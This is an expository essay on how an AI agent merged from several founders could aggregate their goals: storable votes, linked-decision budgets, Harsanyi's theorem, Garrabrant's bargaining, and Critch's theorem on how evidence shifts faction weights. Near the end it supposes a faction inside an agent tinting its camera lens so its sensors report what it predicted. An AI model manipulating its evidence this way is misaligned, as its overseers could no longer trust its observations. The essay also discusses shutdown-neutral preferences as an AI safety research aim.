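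Across all sessions, storable votes beat ordinary votes by an average of 38 points with two voters and 4 with six, but did 3 points worse with three. The results closely matched the theory even though the students mostly did not follow the strategies it predicted. Nearly all of them cast more votes when they had more at stake, and this was enough to produce most of the benefit.

The last column of the table is relevant to the founders of a merged agent because they could write the best joint strategy into its code, provided that the factions were only steps in a procedure and could not choose their own votes. Voters who act for themselves don't use that strategy, because each would gain by departing from it.

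Storable votes also give a minority some power without a lottery. If A has 60 votes per decision and B has 40, A wins every ordinary majority vote. Over ten decisions, B could save votes and cast 80 on each of five, winning those five if A spread its votes evenly. A would try to guess which five B had chosen. A might also use control of the agenda to make B use its votes early. Casella mentions this risk, but she thinks the freedom to save votes could also weaken whoever sets the agenda.

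### Budgets for strong claims

Another approach limits how often a faction can claim that a decision is important to it. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, consider two people choosing between options *a* and *b*. Each person's preference for *b* over *a* is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. They would like to choose the option with the higher total value, but if they decide only once, someone with a weak preference will claim a strong one.

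Suppose they face 100 such decisions and report their preferences on all of them together. Each person must report each of the four values exactly 25 times. Exaggerating one preference therefore means understating another, so each person does best to save strong claims for the decisions that matter most to them. Each person would still have to misreport about 7 of the 100 preferences on average, because real preferences will rarely divide into four groups of exactly 25. With 10,000 decisions, the proportion falls to about 0.7%.

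Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version of this result for any target rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would give one party more without giving another less. As the number of linked decisions grows, the chance that any given decision departs from the target rule approaches zero, and so do the gains from collusion. A party that lies as little as its budget allows can expect close to its target payoff, whatever the others do.

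*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the definition of approximate truthfulness, which had limited the number of lies too tightly. The theorem holds with a looser limit, and the proportion of lies still approaches zero. For the special case of two parties bargaining over trades, *A note on linked bargaining* uses a more refined mechanism to improve the rate of convergence from polynomial to exponential.

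These results favour agents that make very many decisions, but they depend on strong assumptions. The decisions must be independent copies of the same problem, their total value must be the sum of their individual values, and everyone must know in advance how often each strength of preference will occur. If B's most important issues came up twice as often as expected, B would run out of strong claims and have a reason to demand new terms.

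The factions also report on all the decisions together. An agent could arrange this by collecting small decisions into batches, but a batch could not include an emergency that had not yet happened. If the agent carries out all the decisions in a batch at once, no faction has to wait for a concession in return for its own.

Budgets encourage factions to be honest but don't determine how much each faction should get. Before the agent began making decisions, the founders would still have to agree on the target rule, perhaps by using the Nash rule once.

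### Honouring earlier concessions

The gains depend on later cooperation. Suppose Jenny has to decide about the killing first, and the utilitarian faction agrees to let two die if it can control the donation. Once the two have died, the common-sense faction would rather toss a coin for the donation than keep its promise, because it would expect 9.5 instead of 9. The utilitarian faction would then expect −0.5. If it foresees this, it will insist on a coin toss for the killing as well, and both factions will expect 0.

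The deal is worthwhile for the utilitarian faction even if it has little trust in the common-sense faction. Let *r* be the probability that the common-sense faction keeps its promise. Conceding the first choice gives the utilitarian faction an expected gain of 9*r* − 0.5(1 − *r*), which is positive if *r* is above 1/19, or about 5%. In general, when the alternative is a fair coin for each choice, conceding something worth *l* for a promise of something worth *h* is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is more than *l*/*h*. If the two choices were worth 4 and 5 to the faction that concedes first, it would need to be more than 80% confident. As promises become less reliable, trades between choices of similar importance are therefore the first to stop being worthwhile, while trades as lopsided as Jenny's can be worthwhile despite considerable distrust.

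Storable votes and budgets replace some of this trust with a record of what each faction has already used. But Casella assumes that voters can commit to the scheme, and acknowledges that they may want to renegotiate as the last meeting approaches. After Jenny's first choice, the common-sense faction has no votes left and the utilitarian faction still has two, so the common-sense faction would benefit from a rule that made their holdings equal again. A parliament that restores every faction's full seat share before each decision has such a rule. Unless some other rule or threat ensures that concessions are returned, a faction in such a parliament has no reason to give way now for a later benefit.

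## Whether the factions would fuse into one utility function

A merged agent that maximised a single utility function, as in Dai's original weighted-average design, would have no factions and so would not depend on promises between them. Dai thought that merging might take so many fewer resources than trading that any society of AIs would end up as one agent. AIs that can rewrite themselves could do almost the same without a successor if each adopted the combined function. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that such AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

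The most serious objection to modelling a merged agent as a parliament is that its factions would fuse into one utility function. If so, seats, votes and budgets describe at most how the founders negotiated, and the finished agent contains no separate factions that could renegotiate the terms.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports the objection. For two founders, A and B, it assumes the following:

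1. Each founder's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The merged agent's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If both founders are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent, and if both prefer one, the agent prefers it too.
4. Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires an agent to rank any two lotteries or be exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Continuity requires that if Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Independence requires that an agent's ranking of two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three relatively uncontroversial and notes that much of the theory's structure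 depends on independence.

Harsanyi concludes that the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, with fixed, nonnegative weights, plus a constant that affects no choice.

The earlier options *a*, *b* and *c* show why. Option *a* is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, *c* is the reverse, and *b* is worth 0.7 to each. Suppose the merged agent values *a* at 0.8, *c* at 0.2 and an outcome worthless to both founders at 0. A fair coin toss between *a* and *c* is worth 0.5 to each founder. So is a lottery that gives *b* with probability 5/7 and the worthless outcome otherwise. Both founders are indifferent between these lotteries, so the agent must be too. It values the coin toss at 0.5, so it must value *b* at 0.7, which equals the weighted sum 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7. The same reasoning determines the value of every other outcome. The agent therefore trades A's utility for B's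 at the same rate in every decision.

A settlement with fixed weights would be very stable. In the two decisions from the sequence test, an agent with equal weights compares 10 with 1 each time, and each founder gets 10 without promising anything. More generally, any plan that was better for both founders would have a higher weighted sum, so the agent would already have chosen it.

But the theorem does not determine the weights or show that the founders would accept any, so they would still have to bargain over the weights. They would also need utility functions that can be added together. If an AI's goals are spread through a neural network, its founders might have to isolate the parts that encode those goals, or train a successor towards a compromise. The fourth assumption fails for founders with different beliefs, who may want weights that change as evidence comes in.

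### A merger that one founder would refuse

Less than two months after proposing the weighted average, Dai saw that the paperclip and staple founders would not accept it. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both will fail if they fight a destructive war or convert half the universe each.

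Suppose a merged agent would have a 91% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 90% chance if it pursued staples. Without a merger, each founder would have a 30% chance. The table gives each founder's probability of success.

| Design | Paperclip founder | Staple founder |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 30% | 30% |
| Sum with equal weights | 91% | 0% |
| Sum with 49% weight on paperclips and 51% on staples | 0% | 90% |
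| Fair coin, then the winner's goal | 45.5% | 45% |

Changing the weights only changes which founder gets nothing. With a weight of about 49.7% on paperclips, the two goals tie, and the agent is indifferent between tossing a coin and simply picking one of them. The slightest change in the odds would break the tie.

Both founders would accept the coin toss, but neither certain outcome is acceptable to both. They therefore need an agent that prefers the coin toss to either outcome. An agent that satisfies the independence axiom cannot prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard might refuse to merge into a third rational AI, but agree to merge into an irrational one. In Dai's view, the standard theory describes individuals and may be inadequate for an agent that has to represent a group.

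Dai thought the founder with the worse odds would insist on close to a 50% chance of success, which seems too strict. With the numbers above, both founders would gain from merging if the coin gave paperclips a chance between about one third and two thirds.

Fixed weights work better when the founders can share. Suppose each founder's utility is the square root of its share of the universe. An agent with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would then give about 60% to the first founder and 40% to the second, without randomizing. If utility were proportional to the share, the agent would give everything to the first founder.

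### Randomising the weights

The founders could toss the coin before they build the successor and give it only the winner's utility function. The successor would then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and each founder would have had a fair chance. They would have to hand over their resources before the toss, because otherwise the loser would back out of the deal. They could hand them to a machine that tosses the coin and then builds the successor.

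However, choosing a single winner can be wasteful. Suppose one goal will have a 90% chance of success and the other 30%, but the founders do not yet know which, and each possibility is equally likely. If a coin decides the goal in advance, each founder has a 30% chance of getting what it wants. An agent that maximizes an equally weighted sum of their utilities would wait to learn which goal is easier and pursue that one, giving each founder a 45% chance. Both founders would therefore accept the weighted sum. In Dai's example, the staple founder refuses because it already knows that it has the worse odds.

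The founders can combine the advantages of the two methods by drawing the weights at random instead of the winner. They could give the successor weights of 55% and 45%, and toss a coin to decide which goal gets the larger one. If the goals' chances of success turn out to be 91% and 90%, the successor pursues the goal that won the toss. If they turn out to be 90% and 30%, it pursues the easier goal whichever way the coin landed.

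Founders can also reproduce a Nash bargain by drawing the agent's weights at random. With 80/20 credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash rule gave *a* with probability one third and *b* otherwise. An agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 chooses *a*, and one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 chooses *b*. Drawing the first pair with probability one third and the second with probability two thirds therefore gives the same result as the Nash rule.

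The founders still have to agree on the probabilities for the draw, which raises the same disputes over fallbacks and threats as before. But the bargaining ends before the agent exists. The agent then has one utility function, and the founder who lost the draw has no representative inside it who could ask for another.

### Fair bargains and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, has argued that the agent itself may reasonably violate the independence axiom. He ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the expected utilities that different value systems assign to them. With two equally weighted value systems, this gives the same ranking as the Nash rule with a disagreement point of zero, which multiplies their expected utilities.

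His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. Moving there would suit him much better than either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They will take the offer if it comes, but they have to decide where to go if it does not.

Suppose Atlanta is worth 6 to Alice and 2 to Bob, Boston is worth 4 and 5, and California is worth 4 and 10.

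| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 36.96 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 9 | 36 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options makes Atlanta the better fallback, which violates independence. Bob already gets so much expected utility from California that switching the fallback from Boston to Atlanta lowers his total by only about 7%, while it raises Alice's by 10%.

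The usual reply is that someone could exploit the couple. If the offer does not come and they compare the two cities again, Boston wins by 20 to 12, so they would pay a small fee to switch. They would be paying to live in Boston when they could have planned to go there for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) requires an argument of this kind to show that an agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

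Garrabrant answers that the couple would follow the plan they chose, or would have chosen, before they knew about the job, rather than compare the cities again. This protects them from the exploiter, but Bob has to accept 2 rather than 5 in return for a benefit he would have received if things had turned out differently. He therefore has every reason to call for a new calculation if he can.

Others try to avoid the violation by describing the outcomes more fully. Moving to Atlanta after Bob has had a good chance of a job in California may be a different outcome from just moving to Atlanta. If the couple's utility function can depend on whether the offer came, it can rank Atlanta higher in one case and Boston higher in the other. The couple then no longer violates the axiom, but the axiom rules out much less, since almost any violation could be redescribed in this way.

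Another reply is that Alice and Bob could do better with compensation. If they can transfer utility one for one, they can plan on Boston as the fallback and have Bob transfer 0.5 to Alice. She then expects 4.5 and he expects 8.5, so both are better off than with Atlanta as the fallback. Garrabrant chose a large decision because he wanted a case without efficient compensation. The founders of a merged agent may or may not be able to compensate each other efficiently, depending on whether they value divisible resources or all-or-nothing goals like Dai's.

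Even if Garrabrant is right, a merged agent would not necessarily need a parliament. A program without delegates could multiply two expected utilities and choose the plan with the highest product. But it would have to choose one plan covering every contingency at the start and keep to it. If it recalculated after each piece of news, it would reopen the bargain even though no faction had asked it to.

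### Committees in which every faction has a veto

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the merged agent's preferences are complete. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a committee with incomplete preferences. One member prefers pepperoni pizza, the other prefers mushroom, and both must agree to any change, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. It is not indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap either one for the other.

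No utility function over pizzas describes the committee's choices. But nobody can take its money through a cycle of trades, because it accepts only changes that leave no member worse off. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. The number of members it needs depends on how the options are ordered.

Wentworth also argues that markets work like this. Traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth among themselves, so what the market does depends on who became rich along the way. Factions with separate budgets are in a similar position. Wentworth suggests that human minds might work this way too, although a person's choices could match those of a committee without her mind containing one.

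A merged agent with vetoes would pass the coalition test, but it might be stuck with an outcome that nobody would have chosen.

### How the factions could contract their way to one utility function

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that factions with vetoes would make contracts until the agent as a whole had a utility function. They credit the argument to the AI researcher Nate Soares, whose *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells the conversations it came from.

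In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and accept an offer only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John will veto anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David will veto pepperoni. This pattern, in which the agent prefers one option to another but can compare neither with a third, is what Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. The contract removes it in four steps:

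1. Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy.
2. In return, David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni.
3. They estimate how often each kind of offer will come up. If one promise would apply more often than the other, they agree that it will take effect only with a certain probability. They choose the probability so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before.
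4. They draw random numbers to determine which promises take effect, and then keep to the result.

Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Without a contract, they veto both changes.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
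| No contract | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both promises always apply | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| David's promise applies a quarter of the time | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David would reject the contract in the second row because he would give up anchovy too often. The contract in the third row keeps the chance of anchovy the same as without a contract and replaces every chance of mushroom with pepperoni, so both gain 0.2.

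If both promises take effect, the committee ranks the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, as would an agent that gave David's and John's utilities equal weight. If only John's promise takes effect, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked against each other, but both are better than mushroom. A utility function can treat the two as tied, for example by giving David's utilities two thirds of the weight. Either way, the contract turns the committee into something an observer could describe with a single utility function. The contract's random draw serves the same purpose as the random weights that would have satisfied the paperclip and staple founders.

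Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a full proof. They assume that the factions agree about which offers are likely, that they can make any contract they like, and that bargaining does not break down. When circumstances change, the factions may need a contract that specifies a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

Making a contract can also reduce the parties' payoffs. If writing theirs reduced John's and David's by more than 0.2 each, they would leave their preferences incomplete. A commenter on the post cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that bargainers with private information sometimes miss trades that would benefit both. This is less of a risk for founders who can read each other's goals. Some promises would also be worthless because the relevant offer never comes. Wentworth accepts that the factions would then have no positive reason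 to complete their preferences.

### Can preferences stay incomplete?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the argument depends on an assumption about how the committee decides. In his comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he calls this assumption the myopic veto rule. Under this rule, the agent rejects an offer if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what the agent has now, regardless of what might come next. The question matters to Thornley because he hopes that an AI with suitably incomplete preferences would neither resist being shut down nor try to cause its own shutdown, and a contract that completed those preferences could prevent that.

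He proposes an alternative called the Caprice Rule. An agent should avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to one. It may choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. Suppose an agent has mushroom and knows it can later swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent will not keep the mushroom, because it could have had pepperoni. It gets the benefit of the contract without forming a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

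Thornley argues that an agent that can foresee the offers can follow the Caprice Rule and doesn't need a contract. An agent that can't foresee them will never find out that it missed a better option, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Only a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent would have a reason to complete the agent's preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues more broadly that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards.

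Wentworth replied that agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. For example, suppose John and David have mushroom, and that with probability *q* they will later be offered a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which they would accept. Taking anchovy now is then worth 3 − *q* to David and 1 + 2*q* to John, while keeping mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. If *q* is above one half, both prefer to take anchovy. If it is below one half, David still prefers anchovy but John prefers mushroom, so the Caprice Rule permits either choice.

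Another commenter objected that keeping the mushroom still looks like a mistake, because taking the anchovy leads either to pepperoni, which is better for both, or to anchovy, which the pair does not rank below mushroom. Thornley replied that a rule requiring agents to prefer such options would produce cyclic preferences. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* similarly argues that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences must either violate transitivity or allow them to disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. Incomplete preferences therefore have a drawback even for an agent that plans ahead.

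*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives Thornley's side of the debate a more formal basis. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that an agent can follow this rule without accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He also shows that its choices will not gradually fill in all the gaps in its preferences. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. Under his assumptions, each group will still contain at least one option that the agent may arbitrarily choose, however many unforeseen options appear.

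Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, since the agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the agent would have been just as willing to pick another plan, and might do so if it faced the same choice again. His paper gives the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it prefers hay.

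These defences work better for a single agent with gaps in its preferences than for a committee of factions, because each faction plans ahead only for itself. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and both know that offers of anchovy and then pepperoni are coming. A single agent following the Caprice Rule would accept the anchovy. But once the pair has anchovy, David can veto pepperoni to keep it, since anchovy is worth 3 to him and pepperoni only 2. John would then get 1 instead of the 2 he gets from mushroom. Unless David can commit to accepting pepperoni, John will veto the anchovy, and they will keep mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

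Petersen notes that his results concern one agent with one set of preferences, and that building such an agent out of several subagents is a different project. He considers collusion between the subagents the main initial obstacle to it. Thornley's dilemma is less of a problem for Wentworth and Lorell when the agent is a merger, because its founders are the far-sighted designers Thornley has in mind. They could complete the agent's preferences before the handover, or leave them incomplete and build in the Caprice Rule.

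Whether the factions fuse therefore depends largely on whether they can make binding promises. Once the pepperoni arrives, David has a motive to break his promise, as does any faction that has already received its side of a trade. If the founders write the contract into the code and the factions are only steps in a procedure, David no longer has a veto when he would want to use it, and the agent can act on a single utility function. If the factions are working parts that keep their vetoes, they may remain a coalition, the kind of agent Richard Ngo describes in his work on coalitional agency.

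## How new evidence shifts power between factions

Harsanyi's theorem gives a merged agent fixed weights only if its founders agree on the probabilities. Founders might share all their data and still disagree because they started from different assumptions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves what should happen to the weights in that case, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops the result further. One motivating case was two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI or race to build their own.

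### The theorem

A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible series of observations. Before the agent starts, each founder judges a policy by its own beliefs. The policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be a Pareto improvement on it. Critch shows that under any Pareto-optimal policy for founders A and B, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

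Here w₁ is A's starting weight. P₁ is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed, given the actions it took. E₁ is the utility that A would expect from the action after updating on the same observations. The other three terms are the same quantities for B.

The agent therefore uses A's beliefs in two ways. It uses them to predict how well an action will serve A, even if B disagrees with the prediction. It also raises A's weight relative to B's whenever A gave a higher probability than B to what the agent observed. If the founders have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

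The formula follows in three steps:

1. The agent can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer the founders form a region with no dents. Every Pareto-optimal point on the edge of such a region maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities.
2. Each founder's expected utility is an average over possible observations. If the agent will see either red or green, A's expected utility is P₁(red) times what A expects after red, plus P₁(green) times what A expects after green.
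3. The weighted sum therefore has a red part and a green part. What the agent does after seeing red affects only the red part, so it should maximise w₁P₁(red)E₁ + w₂P₂(red)E₂.

Critch also explains the result as the settling of bets. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Both would like the agent to favour Alice if the Horsemen appear and Bob if they don't. The agent's policy is not Pareto-optimal if it leaves unsettled any bet that both would accept. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the formula gives Alice 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82% of the weight, if the Horsemen appear. If they don't, Bob gets about 89%.

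### The cake

In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Under the formula, the second policy is best when the starting weights are equal. After the robot sees a red cake, the weights are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

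A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's weight is below one third, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour. Between one third and two thirds it always splits the cake, and above two thirds it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly one third, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still get at most 20.

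A shift in weights doesn't always change the decision. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, betting the whole cake would be worth 18 to each, so the robot would still split it. The bet becomes worthwhile when both are more than two thirds sure.

### The loser's motive to reopen

Suppose founders A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. If the event happens, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. If it doesn't happen, A ends up with 0.2 and B with 0.8.

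This shift is large enough to change the agent's choice among the earlier options *a*, *b* and *c*. The table shows the payoffs to A and B, in that order, and the payoff each expects given its own beliefs.

| Rule | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay equal | *b*: 0.7, 0.7 | *b*: 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weights follow the formula | *a*: 1, 0 | *c*: 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

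Both founders prefer the second rule when they sign. Once the event has happened, B gets nothing under that rule, whereas equal weights would give it 0.7. B can accept that its forecast was poor and still want its own goal as much as before, so it has a motive to reopen the settlement. The loser of the coin toss between the paperclip and staple founders has the same motive, although both sides agree on the odds in that case.

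The founders' willingness to bet depends on what they expect the loser to do. Suppose A can restore equal weights if it loses, but B can't. B then gains from the bet only if it is at least 58% confident that A will accept a loss. Critch and Russell note that such contracts will help negotiators only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave the case where founders keep some control over the agent for future work.

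Small disagreements can also add up to a large loss of power. Suppose A assigns a 60% probability to each of a series of independent events, B assigns 50%, and the events happen 60% of the time. If A and B start with equal weights, after 100 events A has about 88% of the weight and B has 12%. After 500, B has less than 1/20,000 of the weight. B would lose far less if its original beliefs allowed it to learn the true rate, because its forecasts would catch up with A's.

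### What the founders have to reveal

Under Critch's theorem, as under Harsanyi's, the founders still have to bargain over the starting weights. Critch points out that even a policy that serves only one founder can be Pareto-optimal.

The theorem also assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If B knows that A has seen data B hasn't, B should move towards A's view before betting against it. Critch suggests that a founder might give up some weight in return for another's information.

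Founders may also misreport their beliefs. Suppose the founders in the table above have already agreed on equal weights, and A then claims to give the event a probability of 60% instead of 80%. If the event happens, A's weight is 0.75 and the agent still chooses *a*. If it doesn't, A's weight is one third rather than 0.2, so the agent chooses *b* instead of *c*. By its real beliefs, A expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, compared with 0.8 if it reports honestly. B expects only 0.56, which is less than it would get with no bet. Founders who can inspect each other's forecasting systems might catch the lie, but reading a stated goal in the code would not reveal it.

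If factions are working parts of the agent, they may interfere with the evidence. In Critch's version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about what colour the robot's sensors will report. A faction that controlled the camera could get the cake by tinting the lens so that the sensors reported the colour it had predicted.

### Trading votes across possible universes

In 2014 Dai described a trade that can take power away from a faction even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. He imagined Tom, a total utilitarian who values future lives almost as much as present ones, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10^120 computing operations or unimaginably more. They agree that Tom will give Eve his $1 million if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom's expected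 loss is $450,000, but he accepts because money spent on the future could do far more good in a large universe.

Dai thought the delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals. Delegates who care about astronomical numbers of lives would trade their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Physicists now think our universe can probably support only a finite amount of computation. If the delegates made the trade while that was still uncertain, those who care most about the far future now have almost no power.

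For example, suppose utilitarian and egoist delegates have equal seats, and small and large universes are equally likely. Controlling all the person's resources is worth 1 to the egoists in either universe. It is worth 1 to the utilitarians in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, and partial control is worth proportionally less. If they split the resources equally, the utilitarians expect 250.25 and the egoists 0.5. With that split as the fallback, the Nash rule gives the egoists everything if the universe turns out to be small and about a quarter of the resources if it turns out to be large. This raises the expected value to about 375 for the utilitarians and about 0.62 for the egoists.

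This is closer to vote trading than to a bet. The factions agree about the facts and differ over where their influence matters most, so Critch's formula would not change the weights. The faction in control can still change even when the weights are fixed. If the agent counts a unit of utilitarian value as one hundredth of a unit of egoist value, the egoists win in a small universe by 1 to 0.01 and the utilitarians win in a large one by 10 to 1. Dai says a version of his problem also arises for maximising expected choiceworthiness.

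### Can a deal bind if nobody made it?

Dai still cared about the lives that even a small universe could support, so his own delegates had apparently made no such trade. He asked whether he should act as if they had anyway. An agent might reason that it should follow the plan that would have been best before it knew the size of the universe, as Garrabrant's couple keep to the plan they would have made before the job offer. If it honours only the deals its factions actually made, it misses gains that every faction would have wanted.

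Dai found the conclusion counterintuitive and thought that the decision theory behind it might be wrong or might not apply to humans. He returned to the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, where he granted that a total utilitarian might not accept it. He also suggested another use for the utilitarian delegates' remaining votes, looking for ways that our decisions could affect universes larger than our own.

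An imaginary deal may have no definite terms. Suppose the chance of a large universe had been 10% instead of 50%. The utilitarians could have taken complete control of the large universe and kept between 0% and 44% of the small one, and both factions would still have gained. A real contract would specify the share, but without one, the agent has to assume a theory of bargaining to work out how much the utilitarians have lost.

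Under the deal, the egoists would also have had to give up most of their power if the universe had turned out to be large. A person who would not have lived almost entirely for the far future in that case can't fairly hold the utilitarian delegates to their side of the deal. Some people might be unable to live that way even if they tried, because years of self-denial would leave them too exhausted to work well.

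The property rights approach rejects such deals for a different reason. Lloyd argues that the "dead hand" of a person's past evidence should not govern her. In his earlier example, the first theory pays now for a promise that the second will redirect about 25 units of its later money. If the money arrives, Lloyd would not enforce the promise as written, but would ask what the theories would have agreed to if they had known the money was coming. The second theory would have offered only about 5 units, because the promise would have been much more expensive for it.

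This rule would return the utilitarian delegates' votes once they learned that the universe was small. But it would discourage real deals. Lloyd's figures imply that the first founder expects about 36 if the other keeps its promise, 0 if they make no deal, and −33 if it gives up everything it agreed to and the other's promise shrinks to 5 units. It signs because it expects strict enforcement. If it had read the rule in the code, it would not expect that and would refuse.

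In 2019 Dai called his question "a central open problem in the moral parliament model" in the forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (richard_ngo, 2019). A commenter suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate (how much less they value the future than the present), or having separate delegates for each combination of discount rate and concern for others. The commenter suspected that the problem could return in another form. It does in the numerical example above, where no faction discounts the future and the trade depends only on how much more the utilitarians value a large universe.

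A parliament could forbid all trades across possible universes, but it would then sometimes choose a policy that every theory ranks below another available one. The founders of a merged agent can write the trades they want into its code and state that no others count.

### Facts, moral arguments and the passage of time

Factual evidence can shift power between factions by settling bets or triggering conditional trades. The delegates in a moral parliament normally share the person's factual beliefs. Lloyd, for instance, gives every theory the beliefs that the person's evidence best supports. The delegates therefore have nothing to bet on, and when the person learns a new fact, only trades like Dai's can shift power between them. The founders of a merged agent can have different beliefs, so factual evidence can change the weights themselves.

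Moral evidence changes a person's credences in moral theories, and therefore the theories' seats in her moral parliament, but a merged agent's weights don't respond to it unless the founders provided for that. Lloyd thinks moral evidence should also weaken old contracts between theories. If a theory gives up resources now in return for resources later, and the person loses most of her credence in it in the meantime, it should not receive everything it was promised. His procedure works out what the theories would have agreed to if the person had always had her present credences.

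The two kinds of updating can involve the same arithmetic. Suppose one person has equal credence in a religion that gives the Four Horsemen a 90% chance of appearing tomorrow and a secular outlook that gives them 20%. If they appear, her credence in the religion rises to 82%, the same as Alice's weight. She now has a reason to follow the religion's ethics, assuming they are true if the religion is. Bob has only lost a bet, and Alice's better forecast is no evidence that her goals are better than his.

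Critch observes that an agent following his formula behaves as if a hidden fact determined both how the world works and which goals are right. Settling a bet might feel to the agent like finding the answer to a moral question, and an observer who saw only its choices might not be able to tell the two apart either. The difference matters if a faction asks for its old seats back, because restoring seats it lost in a bet takes something from the faction that won, while restoring seats it lost because the person changed her mind gives power to a theory she no longer believes.

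The passage of time alone should not change the credences or the weights, because an agent that learns nothing has no observation that one faction predicted better than another. An uneventful day can still be evidence. If tomorrow passes without the Horsemen, Alice loses most of her weight because she predicted that they would come.

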